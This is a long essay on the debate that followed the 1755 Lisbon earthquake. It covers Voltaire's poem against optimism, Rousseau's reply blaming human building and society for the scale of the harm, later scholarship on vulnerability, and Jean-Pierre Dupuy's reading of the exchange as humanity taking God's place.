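# The 1755 Lisbon earthquake debate: Voltaire, Rousseau and Jean-Pierre Dupuy on catastrophe

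## The Lisbon earthquake and Voltaire's case against "all is well"

The Lisbon earthquake of 1 November 1755 destroyed the Portuguese capital and started a debate about whether such a disaster can belong to a world that a good God made and still looks after. The two main texts, both from 1756, are a poem by the French writer Voltaire against the doctrine that "all is well" and a long letter of reply from the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In his short 2005 book *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy read the exchange as the moment when humanity began to replace God as the one answerable for catastrophe.

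### The disaster and the first explanations

The earthquake began under the Atlantic, south-west of Lisbon, at about half past nine in the morning. About forty minutes later, the first of three tsunamis flooded the city. Fires burned for five days in the districts that stayed dry. It was All Saints' Day, the churches were full, and some of the fires started from fallen altar candles, according to Strickland in *How Leibniz would have responded to the Lisbon earthquake*. Lisbon was then much more important in Europe than it is now, with about 275,000 inhabitants and an empire on three other continents. Marques (2005), in *The Paths of Providence*, reports that only about 3,000 of its 20,000 buildings remained fit to live in.

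Nobody knows how many people died. Figures from the time range from 6,000 to more than 100,000. Kleiman, Philippe Rousseau and Belo (2014), in *Le tremblement de terre de Lisbonne de 1755*, prefer the specialists' estimate of 12,000 or 13,000. Marques gives 10,000 to 15,000. Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *Rousseau versus Voltaire on Optimism*, cites 15,000 to 20,000 in all, up to 10,000 of them in Lisbon itself. The economic historian Álvaro Pereira estimated 30,000 or 40,000 in the city alone. The "hundred thousand" in Voltaire's poem was one of the figures circulating at the time, but it is between two and ten times as high as these modern estimates. The exact toll matters little to his argument, because his hardest question, about dead infants, would stand even if only one had died.

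Kleiman and colleagues attribute the fame of the Lisbon earthquake partly to the city's standing, but more to the date. The earthquake struck in the middle of the Enlightenment's quarrels over religion, and people on every side could use it in their arguments. The death toll does not explain its fame, since the 1923 Kanto earthquake in Japan killed about 130,000 people and is far less prominent in European memory.

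In Portugal the quarrel was first about how people should respond to the earthquake. Gabriel Malagrida, a Jesuit whom many people regarded as close to a saint, published a pamphlet arguing that God had sent the earthquake to punish the city's sins. He said that people who were putting up shelters in the fields or working on the reconstruction should instead be taking part in processions and penance. The chief minister, Sebastião José de Carvalho e Melo, whom historians call by his later title, the Marquis of Pombal, found this intolerable. He wanted every available hand for the rebuilding and insisted that the earthquake had only natural causes. When asked what was to be done, he is said to have answered, "Bury the dead and feed the living". Marques points out that the line may well be apocryphal, but it describes Pombal's policy.

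Members of Malagrida's circle then prophesied a second earthquake for the first anniversary. Pombal let the day pass, had the public executioner burn Malagrida's pamphlet, and banished him. In 1761 Malagrida was strangled and then burned at the stake after a trial for treason and heresy, at which Pombal's younger brother presided as Inquisitor General. Local accounts of the damage also counted against the theory that the earthquake was divine punishment. People in Lisbon said that a whole row of brothels in the "Dirty Street" was untouched, while most of the churches collapsed on their congregations.

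### The problem, and the optimists' answer

Philosophers had been working on the general problem for two thousand years. It concerns *providence*, God's care for the world. Christian orthodoxy takes that care to be "particular", reaching each individual. Many eighteenth-century thinkers preferred a "general" providence, under which God lays down universal laws and leaves individuals subject to them. Either way there is a dilemma, traditionally ascribed to Epicurus, which the fourth-century Christian writer Lactantius passed on. Marques sets it out as a table with four cells:

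| | God does not want to remove evil | God wants to remove evil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **God cannot remove it** | God is neither good nor all-powerful | God is good but not all-powerful |
| **God can remove it** | God is all-powerful but not good | Then where does evil come from? |

Christians fall into the last cell, so they have to answer its question. Marques thinks they can do this only by arguing that evil is merely apparent, because an afterlife will make up for it, it is deserved punishment, it educates us, or it would look different if we could see the whole. But someone can also hold that evil is real and that God has a good enough reason to permit it.

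This was the position of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, who coined the word *theodicy* for an attempt to show that God is just and good although evil exists, and used it as the title of his 1710 book. Leibniz argued that before creating anything, God considers every possible thing and every way of combining possible things into a complete history of a universe. Being perfectly wise and good, God compares these histories and creates the best. The actual world is therefore the best possible as a whole, and any evils it contains are part of that best history. In the eighteenth century, *optimism* meant this doctrine rather than an expectation that things would go well. Leibniz never denied that evil exists. He divided it into moral evil (wrongdoing by free agents), physical evil (pain and suffering) and metaphysical evil (mere imperfection).

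The English poet Alexander Pope put a related view into verse in his *Essay on Man* of the early 1730s. In the poem, God acts by general laws and not for the sake of particular people. Human beings have a middle place in a chain that runs from God down through angels, people and insects to nothing, and their apparent defects suit them to that place. What is evil for a part is good for the whole, complaint is pride, and "whatever is, is right". French readers knew the last phrase as *tout est bien*, "all is well" or "all is good". Moses Mendelssohn and Gotthold Ephraim Lessing objected to that translation in 1755, the year the Prussian Academy held an essay competition on Pope's system. People were already disputing the doctrine when the Lisbon earthquake gave them a concrete case to argue over.

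### From the news to the poem

Voltaire had once been fairly close to Pope's view. In *Micromégas*, his 1752 tale about giant visitors from space, a character sees differences and due proportion throughout creation and attributes them to providence. Voltaire's confidence in this view was fading before 1755. Rodriguez-Pereyra mentions the suggestion that the earthquake was the last in a series of blows, following the death in 1749 of Voltaire's lover, the scientist Émilie Du Châtelet, the French court's growing hostility and the failure of some of his plays.

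The news reached Voltaire near Geneva around 23 November. The next day he wrote in a letter of "a hundred thousand ants, our neighbours" crushed on their ant-heaps, and hoped that the Inquisitors had died with everyone else. Scholars commonly say that he wrote his poem on the earthquake in the following week. Strickland dates it to days after the earthquake, but the news had not yet reached Voltaire by then. Jacob (2008), in *L'air de Lisbonne*, argues that he wrote it more slowly, from December into the spring. The early letter that seems to mention the poem may refer to a sermon by Élie Bertrand, a pastor in Bern. A visitor who heard Voltaire declaim the verses in March 1756 described a copy so patched and crossed out that only its author could have read it.

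The standard text of the poem has 234 lines, but a manuscript copy of 19 December 1755 has only 134, according to Jacob's article in Revue Voltaire's *Approches voltairiennes des manuscrits clandestins* (2008). Voltaire therefore added a hundred lines after that copy was made. Some accounts give the poem 180 lines, which may be the length of an intermediate version. Jacob's dating seems right, which means that Voltaire spent months rewriting and discussing the poem and that it is not simply a cry of shock.

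In the preface, Voltaire says that he admires Pope and agrees with him on almost everything, and that he objects only to the abuse of the axiom "all is well." He imagines philosophers telling people who have just crawled from the ruins that all is well, that the heirs of the dead will be richer, that the masons will earn money rebuilding, and that the animals will feed on the corpses. He says such a speech would have been as cruel as the earthquake was deadly. For Voltaire, "all is well," taken absolutely and without hope of a future, is an insult to the sufferings of our life.

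### The defences of God, and the replies

In *Poem on the Lisbon Disaster*, Voltaire first challenges the idea that the earthquake was a punishment. He asks what crime the infants crushed on their mothers' breasts had committed, and whether Lisbon was more vicious than London or Paris. Lisbon is in ruins, he writes, while people dance in Paris. The infants' deaths show that some victims had done nothing wrong, and the sparing of the other capitals shows that guilt, even where it exists, does not determine who suffers. The argument is strong against Malagrida but weaker against the doctrine of original sin, which holds that infants inherit guilt. Later in the poem, Voltaire lists that doctrine among the open possibilities and does not try to refute it.

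The optimist next argues that the earthquake was necessary, because it followed from eternal laws that a free and good God had to choose. Voltaire answers that God "holds the chain: is not himself enchained", in Joseph McCabe's translation of 1912. A maker with unlimited means could have put people on this earth without volcanoes under their feet, or let the same sulphur burn itself out in an empty desert. Anyone who denies this limits God's power while defending him. An optimist who admits it must still explain why we suffer under a just master. Voltaire calls this the knot the philosophers had to untie, and says they have tried to cure the evil by denying it. He also rejects the old comparison of human beings with clay pots, which have no business asking the potter why he made them so. He replies that a pot has no heart to feel the fall when it slips from the potter's hand and breaks.

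In his introduction to Voltaire's *Toleration and other essays* (1912), McCabe maintains that Voltaire never believed God to be infinite in power. If so, the argument from God's unlimited means works only on premises Voltaire borrowed from his opponents. That is a legitimate way to argue, but it means he could escape the dilemma himself by giving up omnipotence, which he never openly does in the poem.

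Voltaire makes three objections to Pope's main argument, that particular evils serve the good of the whole. First, he imagines an optimist telling the dying to die in peace, because their homes were destroyed for the happiness of the world, others will rebuild their palaces, the North will grow rich on their losses, and in God's eyes they are worth as much as the worms that will eat them. Offering this as consolation, he says, adds insult to their pain. Second, he asks whether anyone is sure that the universe would have been worse if the earth had not opened under Lisbon. Third, he cannot find anyone who enjoys this general good. A vulture feeds happily on its prey until an eagle tears the vulture apart, a man shoots the eagle, and the man dies on a battlefield, where birds eat him. Every creature suffers in its turn, yet the optimist claims that these individual miseries add up to the happiness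 of all.

If the good of the whole consists of the good of the creatures in it, then universal suffering counts directly against it. The optimist can reply that the creatures also have pleasures, which is true and which Voltaire half admits. The optimist can also reply that the whole has some value beyond the welfare of its members, such as order, but this raises the question of why a sufferer should care about order.

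Voltaire also gives a few lines to the idea that life is a trial and that death leads to something better. He grants that our pains may be passing and that death may end them, but he asks which of us, after coming through that dreadful passage, will claim to have deserved happiness. This is more a worry than an objection. It counts against a heaven that people earn, but hardly against one that God gives freely.

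After going through the defences, Voltaire does not conclude that there is no God. He rejects the dualist solution of a second, evil power, such as the Persian Ahriman, as a monster that frightened people once worshipped. He argues that evil cannot come from a perfect being, or from anyone else, since God alone is master, "yet it exists". He then has two arguers give two of Epicurus's possible answers. One says that God came down to earth and could not change it, the other that he could but did not want to, and Lisbon is destroyed while they reason. Voltaire leaves four hypotheses open: inherited guilt, an indifferent God following his first decrees, defective matter, and a trial. He finds all of them frightening. Nature is mute, he writes, and only a word from God could explain the work. He takes as his guide Pierre Bayle, the French sceptic who had argued that reason cannot solve the problem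 of evil, and learns from him to doubt. Voltaire states his own position as "God I respect, yet love the universe".

### An ending in several versions

Voltaire had trouble ending the poem. In an early version, he told mortals that they must suffer, submit in silence, adore and die. He then changed the last line so that they must submit, adore, hope and die. In the final text, a dying caliph offers God everything God lacks in his immensity, namely faults, regrets, evils and ignorance, and Voltaire remarks that the caliph might have added hope. He also softened another line, changing "I do not question the supreme power" to "I do not rise up against providence". Marques, who compares the versions, finds that the corrections may look insincere and contrived.

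Some evidence supports that suspicion. Friends found the first version too dark, and one of them, Dr Tronchin, asked Voltaire to burn it. Voltaire also kept a copy in which he reversed some of the softening. Rodriguez-Pereyra reports that he wrote "what frail hope!" where the printed text has "our hope", and turned the last line into a question, so that it is no longer clear whether the caliph could have added hope at all. Jacob disagrees that Voltaire was merely being prudent, and thinks that months of discussion with Bertrand and other correspondents shaped the change. Both may be true, since Voltaire could have accepted his friends' point in the spring and thought less of it later. But the annotations make it hard to treat hope as Voltaire's considered answer to Lisbon.

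The revision also changed the thesis under attack. Near the end of the final text, Voltaire calls "all will be well one day" our hope and "all is well today" an illusion. That contrast concerns the present state of things, whereas Leibniz's claim covers the whole history of the universe. Some commentators also find an argument here that the best possible world would leave nothing to hope for. Rodriguez-Pereyra denies that the poem contains this argument, and it would be a bad one anyway, since the best possible history might well be one that improves.

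### Had Leibniz an answer?

Rodriguez-Pereyra argues that Voltaire's attack goes wrong from its title, because nobody held that "all is good." Pope wrote that whatever is, is *right*, and admitted partial evils two lines earlier. Leibniz thought that this is the best possible world, which is compatible with a great deal of evil in it. So Voltaire refutes neither of them by saying that there is evil on earth. He also asks whether the universe would have been worse without the ruin of Lisbon. That question does bear on Leibniz's claim, but Leibniz can reply that God makes the best world, so any other world God might have made, including one with Lisbon intact, would have been worse. This reply is consistent, but it assumes the perfect creator whose justice is in question, and no fact about Lisbon could count against it.

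On the usual account, Leibniz would have given a rather cold explanation of the Lisbon earthquake. This world is the best partly because its laws are simple and universal, and earthquakes follow from those laws. God foresees earthquakes and permits them without willing them for their own sake, and will not suspend the laws to prevent them. The philosopher Martin Lin objects that we would think a human being morally defective for putting order and simplicity above the suffering of an innocent, and asks why God should be held to an easier standard.

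Strickland argues that this account covers only half of Leibniz's view. The laws explain the earthquake, but Leibniz has a separate explanation for the suffering. Pain is a punishment for sin, a preparation for greater happiness, or both. When it is a preparation, the sufferer is like a seed that has to go through changes in the ground before it bears fruit. God doesn't have to intervene to match pains to people, because he arranged the course of nature from the start so that misfortunes often arrive when someone has deserved them. Strickland compares this to the view of the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides that a ship may sink by accident, but it is no accident that a particular man is on board. Leibniz adds that we can never tell which purpose a particular pain serves, so he would not have joined the preachers in blaming the people of Lisbon. He would still have had to allow that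 some of them were suffering for their sins, which puts him nearer to Malagrida than the usual account does.

As Strickland says, this is a reconstruction. Leibniz died in 1716, before the earthquake, and when he wrote about actual disasters, such as the flood of the River Po in 1705, he explained how they happened and didn't discuss the suffering. But the ideas are his own, and they answer part of Voltaire's complaint, which is that Leibniz cannot tell him why the innocent suffer the same evil as the guilty. Strickland's Leibniz would reply that the guilty are being punished, while God is preparing the innocent for something better.

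Voltaire also complained that Leibniz does not show by what "invisible knots" such misery fits into the best ordered of universes, and the reconstruction answers this much less fully. The natural benefits that Leibniz finds in suffering are a better character and a keener taste for the good, which only survivors can gain. An infant killed by a falling wall could benefit only in another life, and Strickland concedes that Leibniz never made clear how death helps to perfect anyone. Strickland also regards it as a strength that the explanation holds for any quantity of suffering, from any cause, so that Lisbon would have given Leibniz no reason to revise it. That is a strength if one already has grounds to believe in Leibniz's God, but an explanation that fits any event equally well explains very little about the earthquake to a reader whom it has left wondering whether to believe.

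Voltaire's charge that optimism is cruel also holds, but it doesn't show that optimism is false. A doctrine can be true and still be a dreadful thing to tell a woman digging for her children. The charge does count against optimism as a consolation, which is one of the things Pope's readers wanted from it. Rousseau, who was one of those readers, reported the opposite experience in his letter of August 1756, writing that Pope's poem eased his troubles and Voltaire's made them worse. He also considered the part played by the people who built the houses, which Voltaire had left out when he looked for the origin of the evil in God, in matter and in the guilt of the human race.

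## Rousseau's reply: providence defended and people held responsible

Rousseau's letter to Voltaire of 18 August 1756, which his editors later printed in *Lettres sur divers sujets de philosophie, de morale et politique*, is mostly about God. The part readers still quote, his remarks on Lisbon's houses, fills less than a page. Rousseau wrote those remarks as one step in a defence of providence, which he begins with how Pope's and Voltaire's poems affected him.

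Rousseau restates each poem as advice to someone in pain. Pope and Leibniz tell him to be patient, because his troubles follow necessarily from the constitution of the universe, and a kind God who would have liked to spare him chose the arrangement with the least evil and the most good. Voltaire tells him that an all-powerful God could have prevented all his troubles, so he should never hope that they will end. Rousseau finds this crueller than the doctrine of a second, evil power. If the origin of evil forces us to deny one of God's perfections, he would rather deny God's power than his goodness. He treats this only as a fallback, and later in the letter he again describes God as powerful.

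Rodriguez-Pereyra thinks Rousseau misses the point here, because neither doctrine would comfort an earthquake victim and Voltaire, unlike the optimists, had not offered his as a comfort. This seems right about earthquake victims, but Rousseau was describing himself, a poor man with an incurable illness, and his account is evidence that optimism consoled at least one person who was suffering.

### "The whole is good"

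Rousseau then clarifies the thesis that Voltaire had attacked. He says that no philosopher ever denied particular evil, the suffering of individual people. Optimists deny general evil. They hold that it was good for the universe to exist and that our troubles were unavoidable in it. He suggests adding an article to make this clear. Instead of *tout est bien* ("all is good"), people should say *le tout est bien* ("the whole is good") or "all is good for the whole".

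Nobody can directly prove or refute that all is well, because that would take perfect knowledge of how the world is made and what its author intended. Rousseau therefore derives it from God's perfections. If God exists, he is perfect, and therefore wise, powerful and just. If he is wise and powerful, all is well. If he is just and powerful, the soul is immortal, and then thirty years of life are nothing to the person who lives them and may be necessary to the universe. Anyone who grants that God exists has to grant the rest, and there is no use arguing about the consequences with anyone who denies it. Rousseau says that God's existence proves Pope's system, not the other way round.

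Rodriguez-Pereyra objects that Rousseau contradicts himself by saying that the truth of optimism is beyond us and then inferring it from God's perfection. But Rousseau rules out only *direct* proofs, and an inference from God's nature is indirect. A harder problem is that the inference can be reversed. If the whole is plainly not good, then no perfect God made it, and Voltaire's readers might take Lisbon as evidence that the whole is not good. Rousseau's claim about human ignorance blocks this argument, because someone who has seen only a fragment of the universe cannot know that the whole is bad. The same ignorance means that Lisbon cannot disprove optimism and that optimism has no support apart from belief in God.

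Voltaire had also complained that he could find nobody who enjoyed this general good. Rousseau answers that other feeling creatures enjoy it. He says a single thinking being may matter more to God than a lifeless planet, but the system that produces and preserves all such beings matters more than any one of them, and the other planets probably have inhabitants too. He grants that feeding worms doesn't compensate a dead man, but adds that the man's children will eat what grows from the soil his body has enriched. This is a better answer than an appeal to order or beauty because it locates the good of the whole in the lives of actual creatures, though it doesn't show that those lives required an earthquake.

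### A providence that makes no exceptions

Rousseau argues that priests and philosophers have both reasoned badly about providence because they look for God's intentions in single events. If an accident had killed Julius Caesar or the famous robber Cartouche in childhood, he says, people would have asked what crime the child had committed. Because they lived, people ask why God let them live. A pious person explains the death as a punishment for the father and the survival as a punishment for the nation. So whatever happens, the devout defend providence and the philosophers blame it.

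Rousseau suggests that in human affairs providence may be neither right nor wrong, since everything follows a common law that applies to everyone. In his view, God preserves genera and species and does not concern himself with how each individual passes this short life. Rousseau compares God to a wise king, who wants his subjects to live happily but needn't check whether the inns are good.

Rousseau uses the examples of Cartouche and Caesar to answer Voltaire's question about the infants of Lisbon. He rejects the question because, in his view, their deaths were not a judgment on them, which also answers Malagrida. But this offers the infants nothing, so Rousseau turns to providence. The greatest idea he can form of it is that each material being has the best possible place in relation to the whole, and each feeling being has the best possible place in relation to *itself*. It follows that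 for anyone who feels his existence, it is better to exist than not. Rousseau applies this rule to a being's whole duration rather than to its life on earth, so it can hold for the infants only if there is an afterlife.

Rousseau also has an argument that needs no afterlife. If it is better for us to exist than not to, that alone would justify our existence, even if nothing ever made up for our sufferings. Voltaire, following Erasmus, had said that few people would agree to be born again on the same terms. Rousseau asks whom Voltaire consulted, since he thinks the rich are bored and men of letters are the unhealthiest and unhappiest of people. He says Voltaire should have asked an artisan, or a peasant in a free country, and doubts that a single mountain-dweller in the upper Valais would refuse. He adds that philosophers who weigh goods against evils forget "the sweet sentiment of existence",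 which is independent of every other sensation. Rodriguez-Pereyra doubts that there is such a sensation, and finds it implausible that it could outweigh any suffering, however great. Rousseau does at least show that Voltaire was generalising from his friends, but his argument concerns the living, and a Valais peasant's willingness to live again doesn't show that existence was worthwhile for someone who died under a wall at three months old.

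Rousseau's argument rests on belief in God, and he admits that reason does not settle whether that belief is true. In his view, theists can offer only probabilities and atheists only contrary possibilities. He believes anyway, because he finds doubt too violent a state for his soul and because hope adds weight to the side of belief. He concedes that this "proof of sentiment" cannot bind anyone else, and asks in return that philosophers not distress peaceful people with teachings that are neither certain nor useful. Near the end he contrasts himself with Voltaire, who has fame, wealth and Dr Tronchin for a friend but finds only evil on earth, while Rousseau, obscure and ill, finds that all is well. He attributes the difference to his having hope while Voltaire has enjoyment.

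Rousseau says that the arguments for and against providence are evenly balanced, and hope can decide the question only if they are. A reader who thinks the Lisbon earthquake tips the balance against providence will not be persuaded by how much Rousseau wants it to exist. He is unusually frank about this desire, writing that he feels providence, believes it, wants it and hopes for it, and that this is the one dispute in which he will not forget his own interest.

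### Twenty thousand houses

Early in his reply, before he turns to Lisbon, Rousseau says that moral evil can only come from man, who is free, perfected and therefore corrupted. He thinks some physical evil is unavoidable wherever there are human beings, because matter that can feel and yet cannot suffer is a contradiction. But he holds that most of our physical evils are also our own work. He exempts death, which he says is hardly an evil except for the preparations people make before it.

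Rousseau uses the earthquake as his example, telling Voltaire that nature had not gathered twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys in Lisbon. If the inhabitants had lived more spread out and in lighter houses, the damage would have been much smaller, perhaps nil. Everyone would have fled at the first shock and been twenty leagues away the next day, as cheerful as if nothing had happened. Instead, people stayed near the wreckage and exposed themselves to further shocks, because what they would have left behind was worth more than what they could carry. Rousseau asks how many died because they wanted to fetch their clothes, papers or money. He adds that a man's person has become the smallest part of him, and seems hardly worth saving once he has lost the rest.

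Rousseau also responds to Voltaire's wish that the earthquake had struck a desert. He says earthquakes do happen in deserts, but nobody mentions them because they do no harm to city gentlemen, the only people thought to matter. He asks whether nature must obey human laws, so that people need only build a city somewhere to forbid an earthquake there.

This passage condenses an argument from Rousseau's *Discours sur l'origine et les fondemens de l'inégalité parmi les hommes* (*Discourse on Inequality*) of 1755. Voltaire had called it a book against the human race. Rousseau replies that he was pleading the cause of the human race against itself, by showing people how they caused their own misfortunes and so how they could avoid them. In the *Discourse*, human beings first live alone and take what nature offers. Difficulties force them to develop skills and tools, and later they live together,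 divide their labour and acquire unequal property. They also develop *amour propre*, a form of self-love in which people value themselves only as far as they think others value them. In Rousseau's account, this history explains why a man would go back into a shaking house for his papers.

### How far the argument reaches

One of Rousseau's arguments is weak. He says that many of the people crushed at Lisbon doubtless escaped greater misfortunes. He adds that it is not certain that any of them suffered more than if they had waited in long anguish for an ordinary death, with heirs and a notary at the bedside, doctors killing them at leisure and priests making them savour death. Marques calls this far-fetched, and surprising from a philosopher who so prized the feeling of being alive, though he adds that Rousseau's real target is the cruelty of doctors, lawyers and priests. The argument also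 undermines Rousseau's passage about the houses, because if the dead were no worse off, it hardly matters that people built so high.

Rousseau's claim about housing is much better, although he had never seen the evidence and some of it goes against him. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* quotes a survivor named Davy, whose house shook so violently after the first tremor "that the upper stories immediately fell". This supports Rousseau on tall buildings, as does Marques's remark that many wooden houses of the common people were still standing after the shock. But fires then burned most of those houses down. Fleeing was also dangerous. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes survivors running to the bank of the Tagus, where the tsunami, with waves of six to nine metres, killed many of them. Many victims were in church, so their deaths had little to do with the height of their homes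 or their love of money.

Even if Rousseau were right about every building, he would have explained only the scale of the harm, not why there are earthquakes. Voltaire was asking why a God who foresaw the city had chosen laws that would destroy it, and Rousseau's jibe about building cities to forbid earthquakes does not answer that. Rousseau can reply only that such laws are good for the whole, which brings him back to the argument from God's perfection. Rodriguez-Pereyra adds the case of an animal that burns in a fire started by lightning. The animal is not responsible for its suffering, and Rousseau, who grants that earthquakes in the desert do a little harm to animals, has no human being to blame for it either.

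Causing harm is also different from deserving blame for it. A merchant who adds a seventh floor helps cause the deaths beneath it, but his guilt depends on what he could have known and what else he could have done. The servant who sleeps in his attic is even less to blame, and the infants not at all, so Voltaire's question to the preachers applies to Rousseau as well. Dupuy later accused Rousseau of confusing natural with moral evil. Rousseau comes closest to this in the letter when he shifts from how the city was built to the vanity of the people who died in it.

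Commentators disagree about whether Rousseau thought people could have done otherwise. Rodriguez-Pereyra reads him as saying that evil is inevitable for human beings, because the capacity to improve themselves also corrupts them. Trachtenberg (2022), in *Rousseau on Hazard and Habitability*, reads him as saying that evil is contingent, because accidents threw people together, *amour propre* then grew unchecked, and a better society might have restrained it. The letter supports each reading on a different point. Rousseau says that *some* suffering is unavoidable for creatures with bodies, and also that he wrote to show people how to avoid their misfortunes. Lisbon's high death toll would be one of the avoidable misfortunes. On Trachtenberg's reading, the victims' choices were understandable, perhaps even unavoidable, given their society, so the fault lies more with the society than with them.

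### Hazard and vulnerability

Modern disaster researchers distinguish the *hazard*, the natural event, from *vulnerability*, the social conditions that determine how much harm it does. Russell Dynes (2000), in *The Dialogue Between Voltaire and Rousseau on the Lisbon Earthquake*, credits Rousseau with the first social-scientific view of disaster and perhaps the first attempt to conceive of vulnerability. Dynes, a sociologist who helped found the Disaster Research Center, treats the victims' attitudes as part of their vulnerability, along with their buildings, because pride and social position made them underestimate the danger. Nobody developed the idea systematically for nearly two centuries. Lewis (2014), in *The susceptibility of the vulnerable*, dates the adoption of the word "vulnerability" in disaster studies to 1979.

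Dynes also argues in *The Lisbon Earthquake in 1755* (2003) that Lisbon was the first modern disaster, because the Portuguese state coordinated the emergency response and planned a reconstruction meant to reduce future losses. He does not think this growth of the state had much to do with Voltaire and Rousseau's argument. Trachtenberg corrects him by pointing out that Rousseau, just before the passage on the houses, refers Voltaire to the *Discourse*, a history of how property and political power arose. Rousseau's remarks on Lisbon therefore have a political theory behind them.

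Trachtenberg also extends the idea. The Lisbon earthquake was an exogenous hazard, because nothing in society had made it more likely. Inequality of wealth is endogenous, because society produces it. Flooding from human-caused climate change is both, because a physical process does the damage but people caused that process. He thinks this anticipates the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in 1986 that industrial societies generate their own dangers as they pursue well-being. Trachtenberg notes that Rousseau never connected these ideas himself and wrote little about hazards beyond the lines on Lisbon.

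Others draw different lessons from the same lines. De Meyer (2010) argues in *The Lisbon earthquake and its aftershocks in European Enlightenment thinking* that the disaster strengthened Rousseau's hostility to cities. That fits his picture of people fleeing cheerfully to twenty leagues away rather well, since he was not proposing safer ways to build cities. Zafranchilar (2017), in *Thinking Danger with Jean-Jacques Rousseau*, goes further than Dynes and finds a whole theory of risk in Rousseau, in which people endanger themselves by treating their surroundings as abstract, mathematical space. Part of the evidence is a long dispute in the letter about whether nature is exact. Voltaire had said that carriage wheels may raise a little more or less dust without affecting the journey. Rousseau answers that the dust may do nothing to the carriage and still affect the world. But he is defending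 Pope's chain of being there, and he does not connect the argument with the way people build.

Two earthquakes in 2010 show how much vulnerability can affect a death toll. The US Geological Survey gives magnitude 7.0 for the one in Haiti on 12 January and 8.8 for the one in Chile on 27 February, which means the Chilean earthquake released roughly 500 times as much energy. Yet it killed about 525 people, while the Haitian government put Haiti's dead at about 316,000. That figure is disputed, and a report for the US aid agency put the number between 46,000 and 85,000, but even 46,000 is nearly ninety times the Chilean toll. Chile had enforced earthquake-resistant building rules for decades, whereas Haiti had no building code in force and much of its capital was built of heavy, badly reinforced concrete.

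Buildings explain only part of the difference. The Haitian earthquake struck about 25 kilometres from a crowded capital, whereas the Chilean one began offshore, about 100 kilometres from the nearest large city, and magnitude measures the energy at the source rather than the shaking under a particular house. Chile also suffered losses despite its preparations. Officials wrongly told people on the coast that no tsunami was coming, and the waves killed more than a hundred of them. The comparison therefore supports Rousseau's claim that lighter houses would have meant "much less damage" at Lisbon, but not his suggestion that there might have been "perhaps none". It also bears on blame, since families in Port-au-Prince who lived under concrete slabs had usually not chosen them over something safer.

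Many researchers now object to the phrase "natural disaster" for this reason. Trachtenberg holds that the horrors at Lisbon were a catastrophe but not a natural one, because society turned the movement of the ground into those horrors. This is persuasive about the losses, though the earthquake itself would have happened in a juster society too. Von Meding and Chmutina (2024) criticise their own field, arguing that the dominant way of talking about vulnerability lends political support to neoliberal projects in the name of humanitarianism. They want researchers to challenge the norms by which states create risk. Rousseau's passage is open to the same worry, because it can be read as an indictment of the society that built Lisbon or as a complaint about people who would not leave their money behind.

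### Voltaire's answer

Voltaire replied on 12 September 1756 but did not argue. He called the letter very fine and asked Rousseau to excuse him from philosophical discussions, which he called "only amusements". He was very ill and was nursing a niece who had been in some danger for three weeks, and he would wait until both had recovered before daring to think with Rousseau. He invited Rousseau to visit and assured him of his esteem despite his own "bad jokes". Rousseau later added a note that Voltaire had not written to him since.

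In Book IX of *The Confessions of J. J. Rousseau*, written more than a decade after the exchange, Rousseau says that *Candide* was the answer Voltaire had promised him, published but never sent to him. In this satirical novel of 1759, the tutor Pangloss goes on teaching that all is for the best through war, shipwreck and the Lisbon earthquake. Rousseau adds that he cannot discuss the book because he has not read it, so his account is weak evidence that Voltaire wrote it in reply to him. Voltaire had been losing faith in optimism since the 1740s and didn't need Rousseau's letter to provoke him. Pangloss teaches that private misfortunes make up the general good, and Rousseau had defended something close to that, but so had Pope. No character in the novel discusses how people had built Lisbon's houses, which was the one argument in Rousseau's letter that he had not taken from earlier optimists.

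## Dupuy's reading: humanity put in God's place

The lines about Lisbon's houses matter most to Jean-Pierre Dupuy in Rousseau's letter, because he thinks they started a dangerous way of thinking. Dupuy, who taught at the École Polytechnique in Paris and at Stanford, wrote *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* in the months after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, which killed about 230,000 people. An English translation, *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis*, came out in 2015 with an appendix on the Japanese disaster of 2011. The book moves from Lisbon to Sumatra through Auschwitz and Hiroshima to trace what Dupuy sees as two opposite mistakes. People came to interpret the natural catastrophes at Lisbon and Sumatra as the result of human evil, while survivors of the atrocity at Hiroshima compared it to a tsunami.

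### From theodicy to anthropodicy

Dupuy set out the argument in a lecture in Tokyo in June 2011, *悪意なき殺人者と憎悪なき被害者の住む楽園* (2011). Much of it later appeared in English as *A Paradise Inhabited by Murderers Deprived of Wickedness* (2021). He starts well before Lisbon, when Europeans regarded death and illness as God's just punishment for sin and so had to ask whether God had also caused the sin. Augustine answered that God did not want moral evil but had to permit it, because a creature made in God's image is free to choose badly. Bayle mocked this freedom as the sort of present one gives an enemy to ruin him. Leibniz defended Augustine with his argument about the best possible whole.

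In Dupuy's account, the Lisbon earthquake shattered this system and left two ways of thinking about disaster. Voltaire accepted that such events are purely contingent and that we will never know the chain of causes behind them, a view Dupuy is tempted to call postmodern. Rousseau held that God is not punishing anyone and that people can find a human, almost scientific explanation for what happens to them. Dupuy thinks Rousseau's way now prevails in the West, citing reactions to two recent disasters. After the 2004 tsunami, critics said that tourism, fish farming and building had destroyed the reefs and mangroves that would have protected Thailand's coast. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the *New York Times* ran an editorial headed "The Man-Made Disaster". Others pointed to neglected levees and to National Guard troops who were in Iraq when Louisiana needed them.

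In his essay on Katrina, *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles ?* (2005) ("Are there still natural disasters?"), Dupuy says this victory turned evil into a problem, with causes to find and remedies to apply. Rousseau "simply put man in God's place", so humanity now has to justify itself to itself. Dupuy calls this task *anthropodicy*, a word he credits to the French philosopher Vladimir Jankélévitch, and considers it "impossible and unreasonable". Leibniz could defend God by saying that God sees a whole that we don't, but people can't defend themselves that way.

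Dupuy grants that there is grandeur in wanting to create one's own nature, but he objects that Rousseau's approach leaves nothing outside human control, not even chance. If nothing simply happens to us, every death is somebody's failure. And if every evil is treated as a problem to be solved, people will expect technology to solve them all, including those it has caused.

Dupuy oversimplifies parts of this story. He says that for Leibniz evil is only an effect of our limited perspective, but Leibniz considered it real. Rousseau's way of explaining disasters also hasn't prevailed everywhere. Many people in Aceh, the Indonesian province that the 2004 tsunami hit hardest, explained it as a punishment or a test from God. Dupuy limits his claim to the West, but in 2006 the Texan pastor John Hagee was still calling Hurricane Katrina God's judgment on New Orleans, much as Malagrida had spoken of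 Lisbon.

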